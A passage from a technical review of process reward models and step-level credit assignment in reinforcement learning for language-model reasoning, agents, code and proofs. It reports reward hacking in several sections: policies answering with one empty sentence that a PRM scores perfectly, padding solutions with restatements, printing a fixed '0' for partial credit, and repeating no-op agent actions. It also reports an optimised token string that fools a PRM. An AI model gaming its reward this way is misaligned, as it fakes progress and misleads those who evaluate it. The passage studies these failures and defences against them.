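| Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 2.5 |

The weakest policy gained the most and the strongest gained the least, which fits the idea that step scores matter more when successes are rare. But the policies also differ in size, type and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the base success rate. None of the policies had a success rate close to zero during training either. The LLaMA model trained on MATH, and it already solved 48% of that benchmark's test problems.

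The short GRPO run in the fourth row added only 1.6 points, far less than outcome rewards can add to this model. DeepScaleR started from the same model and trained on harder problems for 1,750 steps. On five benchmarks that appear in both papers, the starting model averages about 49%, GRPO in the P2T study 51%, P2T 59%, and DeepScaleR, according to Cui and colleagues, 57%.

Wu and colleagues also continued training DeepScaleR on its original data with P2T, and its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose by 6.8 points. This is a suitable test for a ceiling because the model had already trained for a long time on outcome rewards. However, attributing the gain to the step scores would require a second run that continued for just as long on outcome rewards alone.

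The source of P2T's gains is also unclear. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the PRM's plain step scores to GRPO raised the average from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing them among the tokens raised it to 53.8%. Yet the division changes the rewards very little under the formula above. The shares $w_i$ in a step add up to 1, so in a step of 50 tokens, the average token's reward rises by 1%. Even a token with all the influence would get only 1.5 times the step's score. It would be surprising if such a small change improved accuracy more than the PRM's scores themselves, and without repeated runs one can't rule out chance. The choice of PRM mattered about as much, with averages between 50.0% and 53.8% across three PRMs.

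### Step scores only where every rollout fails

Most of these trials add step scores to every group, so they don't show what the scores contribute when outcome rewards give no signal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It follows *VeriGate* (2026) in applying ordinary GRPO to groups with mixed results and PRM scores to all-fail groups. The study compared seven step-scoring models, keeping the starting policy, training problems and optimisation budget the same.

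The study's own scorer, RSP, estimates the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning after step t contains no unresolved error. Each step can break sound reasoning, with probability $\alpha_t$, or repair faulty reasoning, with probability $\beta_t$:

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If the reasoning so far is sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a 50% chance of breaking sound reasoning and a 10% chance of repairing unsound reasoning, the new score is 0.46. RSP learns both probabilities from a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K and a larger number of solutions labelled only as right or wrong.

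The study tested the same scorers for selecting among finished solutions and for training. The selection column averages over six models that wrote the solutions, and the training column averages over six benchmarks:

| Step scorer | Accuracy when selecting solutions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% (one attempt) | 63.0% (GRPO) |
| PRM trained on human labels | 69.1% | 59.0% |
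| Scorer trained on outcomes | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| RSP | 74.4% | 65.4% |

The policy averaged 59.2% before training, so adding the PRM trained on human labels to all-fail groups cancelled everything GRPO had gained, even though that PRM was useful for selection. Liu and colleagues found the same difference between selection and training in their survey. Three other scorers, which the table omits, ended between 61.1% and 63.1%.

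RSP is the only scorer with a clear gain over GRPO, and that gain comes from one benchmark, AIME, where RSP scored 38.9% and GRPO 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, RSP averaged 70.7% and GRPO 70.9%. The study reports averaging 16 answers per problem, but every AIME score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/90, as one would expect from a single answer to each of 90 problems. If so, RSP answered 14 more AIME problems correctly than GRPO.

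The trial therefore gives little evidence that step scores help in all-fail groups, at least for a policy that already solves most of its benchmarks. Such a policy may have too few all-fail groups for the scores to matter much. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does report consistent gains from a fixed PRM, but attributes them to how it corrects the PRM's scores, not to process rewards as such.

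### Partial credit on grade-school problems

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the mixture of process and outcome rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Each run used GRPO with five rollouts per problem for 580 steps, and there was one run for each mixture:

| Reward | Reported test accuracy |
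|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The process reward is the share of a solution's steps whose calculations match those of a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that are much too long. It is a single number for the whole solution, and GRPO gives every token in the solution the same advantage. The study therefore tests partial credit, like the share of tests passed in the Manufactoria experiments, rather than credit assignment to individual steps. As in those experiments, failed answers can still receive different rewards.

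Palandye and colleagues caution that single runs can't confirm the ten-point advantage over outcome rewards. A small share of process reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points while larger shares raised it, and differences between runs could explain some of this pattern. The untrained model's 33.1% understates its ability because it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

The accuracy figures may also measure different things. Palandye and colleagues took them from the average test-set reward logged by the training software. For the outcome-only run, average reward equals accuracy, and 53.75% is 709 of the 1,319 test questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 gives the process-only figure of 63.73%. That figure may be the average share of matching steps, in which case the table doesn't show how many questions the process-only model answered correctly.

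The solutions did not clearly improve either. On a sample of 45 questions, the process-only model wrote 10 logically valid solutions, the outcome-only model 18, and the untrained model 25. The process-only model also wrote longer solutions and sometimes repeated steps, which is unsurprising when each matching calculation earns a reward.

Even a confirmed gain might not carry over to harder mathematics. GSM8K problems take between two and eleven short steps, and the reference solution often contains the only sensible calculations. Competition problems can usually be solved in several ways, so a reward for matching one reference solution would penalise correct work that uses a different method. A model this small also makes many arithmetic errors that checking each calculation can catch, whereas a larger model more often fails because it chose the wrong approach.

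## Experiments with multi-step agents and program writing

An agent works in turns, whereas a mathematical solution is one continuous text. In each turn, the agent writes an action, and the environment carries it out and returns an observation, which the agent uses to decide what to do next. Outcome rewards are sparser in this setting because dozens of turns lead to a single result. Steps are also easier to define, since each action and its observation form a natural unit.

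Most of the experiments use two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text version of household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, in rooms the agent must explore. WebShop is a mock shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a written request. An ALFWorld rollout can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*).

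In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that initially solved 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 4.4% of WebShop tasks. In the first training iteration, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. These groups still provided a weak training signal because the trainer deducted 0.1 for an invalid action, but this penalty teaches the policy only to write valid commands.

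### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Rollouts of the same agent task start in the same state and often return to it, for example when an agent goes back to a page of search results. Feng and colleagues' group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) uses these repeats to compare what followed each action that the rollouts in a group took from an identical state. Each action's return is the final reward, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every turn between the action and that reward. The trainer subtracts the state's average return from each action's return, sometimes divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

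Suppose one agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the results, opens the right product and buys it. A second agent goes to the next page of results and never succeeds. The purchase comes two turns after the right click and four turns after the wrong one, so with γ = 0.95 the returns are 0.90 for the right click, 0.81 for the wrong click and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.33, +0.24 and −0.57. These rank the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

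GiGPO needs no extra rollouts, and matching states adds about half a second to a training iteration of roughly six minutes. More than 65% of states in ALFWorld recurred. But when every rollout in a group fails, every return is 0, so the step advantages are 0 too.

With three random seeds, GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 percentage points on both benchmarks. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains with newer models. On ALFWorld, GiGPO raised success from 84.1% to 85.8% for a two-billion-parameter model and from 93.8% to 97.0% for a four-billion-parameter one. On WebShop, the larger model did worse with GiGPO (40.9%) than with GRPO (45.7%).

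### A learned value model

A value model can carry what it learns from one task over to another, so it does not need identical states. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained one in a method called AgentPRM, which repeats three stages:

1. The policy produces 10,000 rollouts, and the trainer averages the outcomes that followed each action in each state.
2. A PRM learns to predict these averages.
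3. The policy writes pairs of responses, the PRM picks the better one, and training makes that response more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its previous version.

A three-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on example solutions, improved from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, and finally 88.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The study had no outcome-only control, so it doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

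In one run, the policy learned to exploit the PRM. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising, but after 400 steps the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement among them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together, and the problem was visible only in the success rate. Retraining the PRM on rollouts from the latest policy allowed further progress.

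AgentPRM can score the steps in a group of attempts that all failed if the policy has succeeded on similar tasks. If the policy has never succeeded on any task, every training target is 0. A variant called InversePRM avoids this problem because it is trained to distinguish an expert's actions from the policy's. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, InversePRM reached a success rate of 82.8% after one round, compared with 73.9% for AgentPRM. Supervised training on the same demonstrations reached 63.4%, perhaps because the supervised policy was never trained to recover from its own mistakes.

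### One yes/no question per turn

Fan and colleagues took their step scores from an existing commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, shows this model the log of a rollout and asks of each turn whether it made progress. If $p$ is the probability of a yes, the trainer adds

$$w\,\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

to the advantage of that turn. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all turns in the group, and $w$ is a weight. With a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a turn that scores 0.45 gets +1.5 and one that scores 0.05 gets −0.5, when $w$ is 1.

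This works even when every rollout fails, because the scoring model has outside knowledge. In the nine all-fail ALFWorld groups of the first iteration, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in 21% of turns. These turns made up 93% of the top-scoring tenth of turns. The scores therefore favoured exploring and handling objects over commands with no effect, though this doesn't prove that each of these turns was useful.

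After 150 iterations, the policy solved 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66.3% under GRPO. The gain was 23.7 points (95% interval 17 to 30) in familiar rooms and 29.2 points in unfamiliar rooms. DM-PRM reached 80% on the validation tasks at iteration 70 and GiGPO at iteration 120, while GRPO never reached it. Scoring cost about $19 per run and took less than 2% of the training time.

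The early lead is consistent with the scores making all-fail groups useful. However, DM-PRM adds its scores to every group, so measuring that effect would require a run that used them only in all-fail groups. The GRPO runs might also have improved further with more training.

The scores rely on some human knowledge of the game. Under the ALFWorld question, opening an unsearched place counts as progress, but returning to a searched one without a reason does not. The trained agent explored more than the GiGPO agent and solved more tasks within 50 turns but fewer within ten. Unlike potential-based shaping, rewarding each turn that looks useful can favour exploration over the shortest route.

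In a further trial, Fan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a simple rule that gave 0 to actions that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 to all others. The policy learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations, its success rate was 11.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 71.1% for DM-PRM, with one run of each.

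The second problem arose on WebShop. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Comparing every turn with the same mean therefore taught the agent to search more and buy less. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 rollouts within three iterations. Comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches fixed this. The final WebShop runs used this comparison and a weight of 0.3.

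### A judge that chooses where to sample

Sampling continuations from every turn of a long rollout takes a lot of compute, so ProVer, the method of Jung and colleagues, uses a language model judge to choose where to sample. The judge compares a successful rollout with failed ones from the same group and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have decided the outcome. The trainer restores the environment to its states just before and just after those turns and samples eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher after the turns, the trainer adds the difference to their advantage.

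The judge therefore affects only which turns get tested. ProVer needs a successful rollout to start from, so it skips groups in which every rollout fails. It also skips groups in which at least half succeed.

ProVer raised average success across ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task from 54.1% to 59.4% for the two-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 64.4% for the larger one. GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts gained nothing on average. Using the same judging model's labels directly as step scores raised success by 0.2 and 2.2 points, respectively. Each figure averages three evaluations, which don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

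The choice of turns was essential. With randomly chosen turns, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. ProVer also keeps only positive differences, so it sometimes rewards a useless segment by chance. If the policy succeeds half the time both before and after such a segment, eight continuations from each point will show a higher success rate after it in about 40% of cases.

ProVer generated between 2% and 17% more text than GRPO. A training step took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search task.

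### Facts that search agents find

An agent that answers questions by searching does not pass through rooms or pages that are easy to match, but different rollouts often find the same facts. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which writes the facts it finds into a store. The trainer groups facts that mean the same thing and estimates how useful each one is. If a fact appears in $N$ rollouts, $S$ of which succeed, its utility is

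$$\frac{S+0.5}{N+1}-\text{the group's success rate}.$$

The added constants keep a single lucky success from producing an extreme estimate. For example, if three of eight rollouts succeed and a fact appears in all three and in one failed rollout, its utility is 0.70 − 0.375 = 0.325. The agent earns a reward when it stores a useful new fact, and 20% of the reward goes to the search that found it.

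When every rollout in a group fails, the formula still gives rewards, but they don't show which facts are useful. A fact that appears in only one of the eight rollouts gets +0.25, and one that appears in all eight gets +0.06. The agent therefore earns a reward for storing any new fact, true or false, and the largest rewards go to facts that few other rollouts found. This may encourage varied searches, but it cannot guide them towards the answer.

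With a seven-billion-parameter model, FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions correctly, compared with 40.5% when it was trained with only outcome rewards. The gain was larger on questions that require several facts. The outcome-only result may understate what outcome rewards can achieve, since they do little to teach an agent to use the fact store well. Search-R1, an agent trained on outcome rewards without a fact store, reached 43.2% in the same comparison.

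Other methods use outside information about the answer. *EG-GRPO* (2026) takes a list of the evidence each training question requires and rewards the turn that first uncovers each piece. *ABSeeker* (2026) works back from the known answer to a set of clues and scores every turn against them. Both can distinguish good searches from bad ones even when every rollout fails, as long as some searches find part of the evidence.

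### Gains and starting success rates

If step scores mattered mainly because successes are rare, the gains should be largest for the policies that start lowest. The trials that report a starting success rate show no such pattern:

| Method and model size | Benchmark | Before training | Outcome rewards | With step scores | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 4.1% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 13.3 |
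| GiGPO, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 14.8% | 77.6% | 90.2% | 12.6 |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | WebShop | 5.2% | 56.8% | 67.4% | 10.6 |
| GiGPO, 7 billion | WebShop | 7.8% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 9.1 |
| DM-PRM, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 7.6% | 66.3% | 90.0% | 23.7 |
| DM-PRM, 1.5 billion | WebShop | 4.4% | 59.1% | 72.2% | 13.1 |
| FactAgent, 7 billion | Seven question sets | 34.9% | 40.5% | 51.2% | 10.7 |

Outcome rewards alone took the small models from about 5% to well over 50%, so these starting rates were low but high enough for training to work. In ALFWorld, the untrained model of Fan and colleagues solved none of the test tasks that required heating an object, yet GRPO raised its success on them to 74.7%. The model probably learned the skills from other household tasks, much as training on small graphs helped with large ones. DM-PRM added 19 points on the heating tasks and 53 points on tasks that required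 examining an object under a lamp, where GRPO reached only 38.2%.

All of these models are small, and most of the trials use the same two benchmarks. ALFWorld has little room left for improvement, since GRPO alone reached 93.8% with the four-billion-parameter model. In the usual WebShop set-up, Fan and colleagues found that 91% of the test goals in a typical environment also appear among the training goals of a given group. When they kept the test goals out of training, DM-PRM scored 77.0% and GRPO 69.2% in one run each, a gain of 7.8 points compared with 13.1 on the standard set-up.

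### Partial credit for programs

A program usually has to pass many tests, so the share it passes can serve as partial credit that is easy to compute. Rewarding that share got training started on the Manufactoria problems.

On more ordinary programming problems, it brought no lasting benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with a reward of 1 only for passing every test. They trained three models with GRPO for 768 updates, using 16 rollouts per problem:

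| Model | pass@1, all tests required | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all tests required | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

For the first model, partial credit sped up early learning, but the lead disappeared. Using partial credit for the first third of training and then requiring all tests to pass gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as requiring all tests to pass from the start. Of more than 3,500 training problems, each reward led to solutions for about 50 that the other did not. These models found enough complete solutions without partial credit, so starting with it helped less than on Manufactoria.

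Li and colleagues also tested whether partial credit moves the policy towards a correct program. They took 392 problems for which no program in the group passed every test, made one small update with the partial rewards, and measured how the probability of a known correct solution changed. The probability barely changed, but it rose clearly when they added a correct program to the group.

One of their examples shows why a higher test score can be misleading. The task is to compute, for each entry of a grid, the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time because the numbers became so large. Another program was closer to the correct method but failed every test because of a logical error. Partial credit reinforces the first program and discourages the second,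 although the second needs only a small repair.

A language model judge compared the failed programs with correct ones. In 57% of the 392 problems, a program it judged to have the wrong approach had a positive advantage, while one it judged to need only a small repair had a negative advantage. The judge's labels may contain errors, but they help explain why the updates largely cancelled out.

Partial credit can also reward programs that make no attempt at the task. *Agnostics* (2025) reports a trial in which programs earned a reward of 0.2 if they ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model often wrote a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a more generous scale, on which a program earns 0.6 if it runs and prints anything, and the remaining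 0.4 depends on the tests.

Making the partial reward smaller does not solve this under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven programs crash and earn nothing, and an eighth prints "0" and earns 0.2, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65. A correct program would get the same advantage if the other seven earned nothing. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would give an advantage of 0.175 to the program that prints "0" and 0.875 to the correct one.

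Scoring the lines of a program is closer to a true step-level reward. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) divides a program into segments and has a PRM score the code up to the end of each one. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) labels steps automatically, trains a PRM on those labels, and uses it in reinforcement learning. Such a PRM can score failed programs if it has learned from successes elsewhere, but it usually must judge code that is too incomplete to run. In *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024), feedback from running finished programs guided a search for solutions better than line-by-line scores did, though that comparison did not involve training the policy.

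### Proof checkers

A proof checker can reliably assess an unfinished proof because it tests each command in turn. The command scores that Kim and Yun take from Lean therefore provide a training signal even when every proof in a group fails.

The gains were small. On MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, training raised one prover's solve rate from 55.9% to 57.1% within 32 attempts per problem, and from 56.7% to 59.2% within 64. A second prover gained 1.4 and 0.6 points. On ProofNet, a harder benchmark where the provers started between 17% and 19%, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +1.4 points. These figures compare the provers before and after training, so they include the effect of outcome rewards. Kim and Yun report that step scores beat outcome rewards alone in most settings.

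Lean can confirm that a command is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) compared three finer rewards with one based only on success or failure, which scored 68.4%. A reward based on the number of commands did slightly better. One based on how much each command automates did slightly worse, as did one that compared the number of open goals before and after each command. Counting open goals may be a poor measure of progress, because splitting a proof into cases creates more goals even when it is the key step.

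## Tests in which step scores mislead, and the designs that answer them

Lean accepts only valid commands, so a policy can't earn step rewards from it with plausible nonsense. A PRM can reward such text, and reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

### Training on a PRM's scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried this on a task far beyond the policy, where outcome rewards give almost no signal and step scores seem most useful. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME competition exam, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They ran the experiment with two PRMs:

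- Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30.
- Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so it gets a perfect score.

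To see what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from wording. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but this does not show that the reasoning improved, because rewording would also leave elaborate but wrong mathematics intact.

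Both PRMs also had weaknesses that showed up without any training. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left only the solution, the Qwen PRM's score dropped by an average of just 0.07, and the score of a larger version of the Skywork PRM dropped by 0.20. A PRM whose score hardly depends on the question can't measure whether a step makes progress on it. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78, but lowered the larger Skywork PRM's by only 0.15.

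A PRM that resists one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. In a separate test, a string of 100 optimised tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score for flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92, even on problems not used in the optimisation. The same attack failed on the Qwen PRM, but the policy exploited that PRM fastest during reinforcement learning.

The study didn't include a run with outcome rewards. On problems this hard, such a run would probably have ended near zero too, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome rewards would have taught the policy more. But this policy lost the ability to attempt the problems at all, whereas a policy that gets no signal stays roughly as it was.

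### What each way of combining scores encourages

Every simple rule for turning several step scores into rewards can be exploited. Suppose a policy makes a three-step attempt in which the last step is wrong, and the PRM scores the steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The policy could pad this attempt with three restatements of the problem, each scoring 0.9, or instead write only one empty sentence that scores 1.

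| Rule | Three-step attempt | Padded attempt | Empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Average score | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Sum of penalties (score minus 1) | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Sum of penalties below 0.8 only | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Summing the step scores rewards every extra step. Averaging them dilutes the effect of an error, so padding still raises the score. Penalizing errors or taking the minimum step score removes the benefit of padding, but an empty output then scores best because it contains no errors.

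Padding also happens in real training. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that policies could earn high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that adding a PRM could leave a model worse than outcome rewards alone. They proposed two fixes, both of which limit the total reward a rollout can collect:

- Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. Good steps then earn nothing and poor steps cost something, as in the fourth row of the table.
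- Differencing rewards a step with its own score minus the next step's score. When the trainer adds up the rewards from a given step onwards, the later scores cancel, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

PURE, a method that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Stop Summation* (2025), replaces the sum with a minimum. The value of a step is the lowest score from that step onwards, so a rollout is worth only as much as its weakest step. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by giving low scores far more weight:

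$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

With T = 0.1, the wrong step in the example gets more than 99% of the weight, and the rewards add up to 0.20. Cheng and colleagues found that training on the sum of step rewards collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched the performance of outcome rewards in about 30% of the training steps. They still considered reward hacking inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward, and recommended checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

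An outcome reward lets a correct solution outscore the empty sentence. If a correct solution has a lowest step score of 0.8 and earns an outcome reward of 1, its total is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the empty sentence. But if the policy never finds a correct solution, the outcome reward adds nothing, and the empty sentence still scores 1.0 while failed attempts score 0.2. The outcome reward therefore offers no protection in all-fail groups, where the step scores are supposed to help.

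### Why some PRMs last longer than others

A PRM's training also affects how soon a policy exploits it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used PURE to compare two PRMs with the same architecture and training solutions. One learned from the human step labels in PRM800K, and the other learned only from a language model's judgments.

With the supervised PRM, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5B version. With the unsupervised PRM, both policies completed all 532 iterations without any sign of reward hacking. Their accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks and three random seeds, was also higher than that of policies trained on outcome rewards. The 7B policy reached 54.3%, compared with 52.6% for outcome rewards, and the 1.5B policy reached 47.3%, compared with 43.2%.

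A third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs. It collapsed after about 30 iterations with the supervised PRM and began to write empty or meaningless answers. It lasted much longer with the unsupervised PRM, but eventually learned to write a single step and stop. In both cases the policy learned to say little, which a reward based on the minimum step score does not prevent.

On the hardest set in ProcessBench, the unsupervised PRM scored 39.8 out of 100 for finding errors, well below the best supervised models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does not fully explain why it was harder to exploit, but the result shows that a PRM's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation in training.

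These runs also show that a policy can learn from step scores without any answer checks. The policies trained on MATH problems and ended with 73–83% accuracy on that benchmark, so they could often earn a high score by solving problems correctly. The small policy could not do this on the AIME problems that Tiwari and colleagues used. That probably made exploitation more likely, although the two studies also used different PRMs.

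A PRM can also become less reliable as the policy's solutions diverge from those the PRM was trained on. This is why AgentPRM's scores kept rising while success fell, and why PRIME updates its scoring model throughout training.

### Mislabelled steps

Some of a PRM's errors come from its training labels. Suppose a step is labelled correct if any of eight sampled continuations reaches the right answer. A correct step whose continuations succeed 1% of the time is then labelled correct only 8% of the time. A wrong step on an easier problem, where the model repairs the mistake in 5% of continuations, is labelled correct 34% of the time. A PRM trained on such labels partly learns to recognise easy problems instead of correct steps.

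*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the Qwen team, found that PRMs trained on labels from continuations generalised worse than PRMs trained on labels from a language model judge or from people. It also found that policies often reach the right answer through flawed steps. A PRM that does not penalise such solutions looks good when researchers test it by using it to select among finished answers, because the test checks only the answer. In many existing PRMs, the lowest score often fell on the final-answer step, which suggests that they had shifted towards scoring outcomes.

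To fix this, the team kept a training example only when the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is much better at locating errors, but it is also the PRM that gave the empty sentence the maximum score. Cleaner labels make a PRM more accurate on real attempts at a problem, but they don't teach it to give low scores to responses that don't try to solve it.

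### Step scores only in all-fail groups

If a PRM is less trustworthy than an answer checker, one precaution is to use the PRM only when the checker's rewards provide no learning signal. *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both successes and failures. When all eight rollouts fail, it sums the PRM's scores from each step through the end of the rollout, then normalizes these sums by subtracting their group mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

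All-fail groups were common in this setup. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 46% of MATH prompts and 83% of prompts from a harder set. One pass of GRPO over the data reduced these shares only to 40% and 78%.

The study also tested the same PRM without the restriction. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy after training on MATH, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Where the PRM's scores apply | Score for the whole solution | Score for each step |
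|---|---|---|
| In every group, replacing outcome rewards | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| In all-fail groups only | 26.7% | 27.8% |

GRPO with outcome rewards alone reached 24.8%, and Dr. GRPO reached 26.6%. Both ways of applying the PRM's scores did slightly better than outcome rewards when the PRM was restricted to all-fail groups, and worse when it was not. The restriction therefore mattered far more than how the trainer applied the scores.

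*VeriGate* reports improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with seven billion parameters. These figures are averages of relative gains, so benchmarks with low scores count heavily. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from a single competition set, and part of the larger model's gain comes from solving one more AIME problem out of 30.

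The most relevant test used only MATH problems on which every sample still failed after a first round of GRPO. Step scores did not make these problems solvable. With VeriGate, 1.6% of answers were correct, compared with 1.7% when the only reward was the PRM's score for the whole solution. A second PRM, not used in training, gave the VeriGate model's solutions an average score of 0.14 and the other model's solutions 0.03, so the model trained with VeriGate had at least exploited the first PRM less.

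Training on these hard problems did help on the six benchmarks, where the average was 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with outcome rewards. The policy may have learned general habits, such as finishing its answers within the 512-token limit, without learning to solve the training problems.

*VeriGate* also includes a proof that its advantages resist one kind of hacking. If the policy finds a trick that adds the same amount to every summed score in a group, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, the normalisation cancels the effect. The proof doesn't cover padding, which changes the sums unevenly. Suppose an all-fail group contains only the three-step attempt from the earlier table and its padded version. The three restatements get advantages of +1.86, +1.23 and +0.61, while the correct first step of the unpadded attempt gets −0.02. Restricting the PRM to all-fail groups limits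 how often this can happen, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

Nor does the restriction protect against a poor PRM, as the earlier comparison of seven step scorers showed.

### Credit up to the first error

A trainer can also limit what it asks of the PRM. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use it only to find the first error in a failed rollout. Their reasoning is that researchers can check whether a PRM has found the first error, whereas no one knows what the correct score for a step would be. The method, called verifiable prefix policy optimisation (VPPO), treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and then works as follows:

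1. Every token in a correct rollout gets a credit of 1.
2. In a failed rollout, tokens before the first error get a credit of 0.5, and all later tokens get 0.
3. The trainer averages the credit within each rollout, takes the mean of these averages over the group, and subtracts it from each token's credit.

Suppose every rollout in a VPPO group fails, and the first error comes a third of the way through each one. The mean credit is then 0.17, so the tokens before the error get an advantage of +0.33 and the rest get −0.17. As long as the PRM correctly locates the first error, VPPO cannot give a correct first step a negative advantage in an all-fail group, whereas the step-level variant in *DeepSeekMath* could do so because of later mistakes.

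When a group has many successes, its mean can exceed 0.5, and correct steps in failed rollouts then get a negative advantage again. For stronger policies, Liu and colleagues replace these negative advantages with 0.

Failed rollouts contain useful material. In a sample of 3,000 failed rollouts, Liu and colleagues found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and that the correct part made up 34% of the rollout on average.

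They also tried restarting from these correct parts on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME exam. On eight problems, all 32 complete attempts had failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. The comparison is uneven because each problem could get 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings, for a total of up to 1,024 further attempts. A problem that the policy solves once in 200 tries has a 15% chance of being solved in 32 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,024, even if the openings don't help.

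#### How accurate the detector has to be

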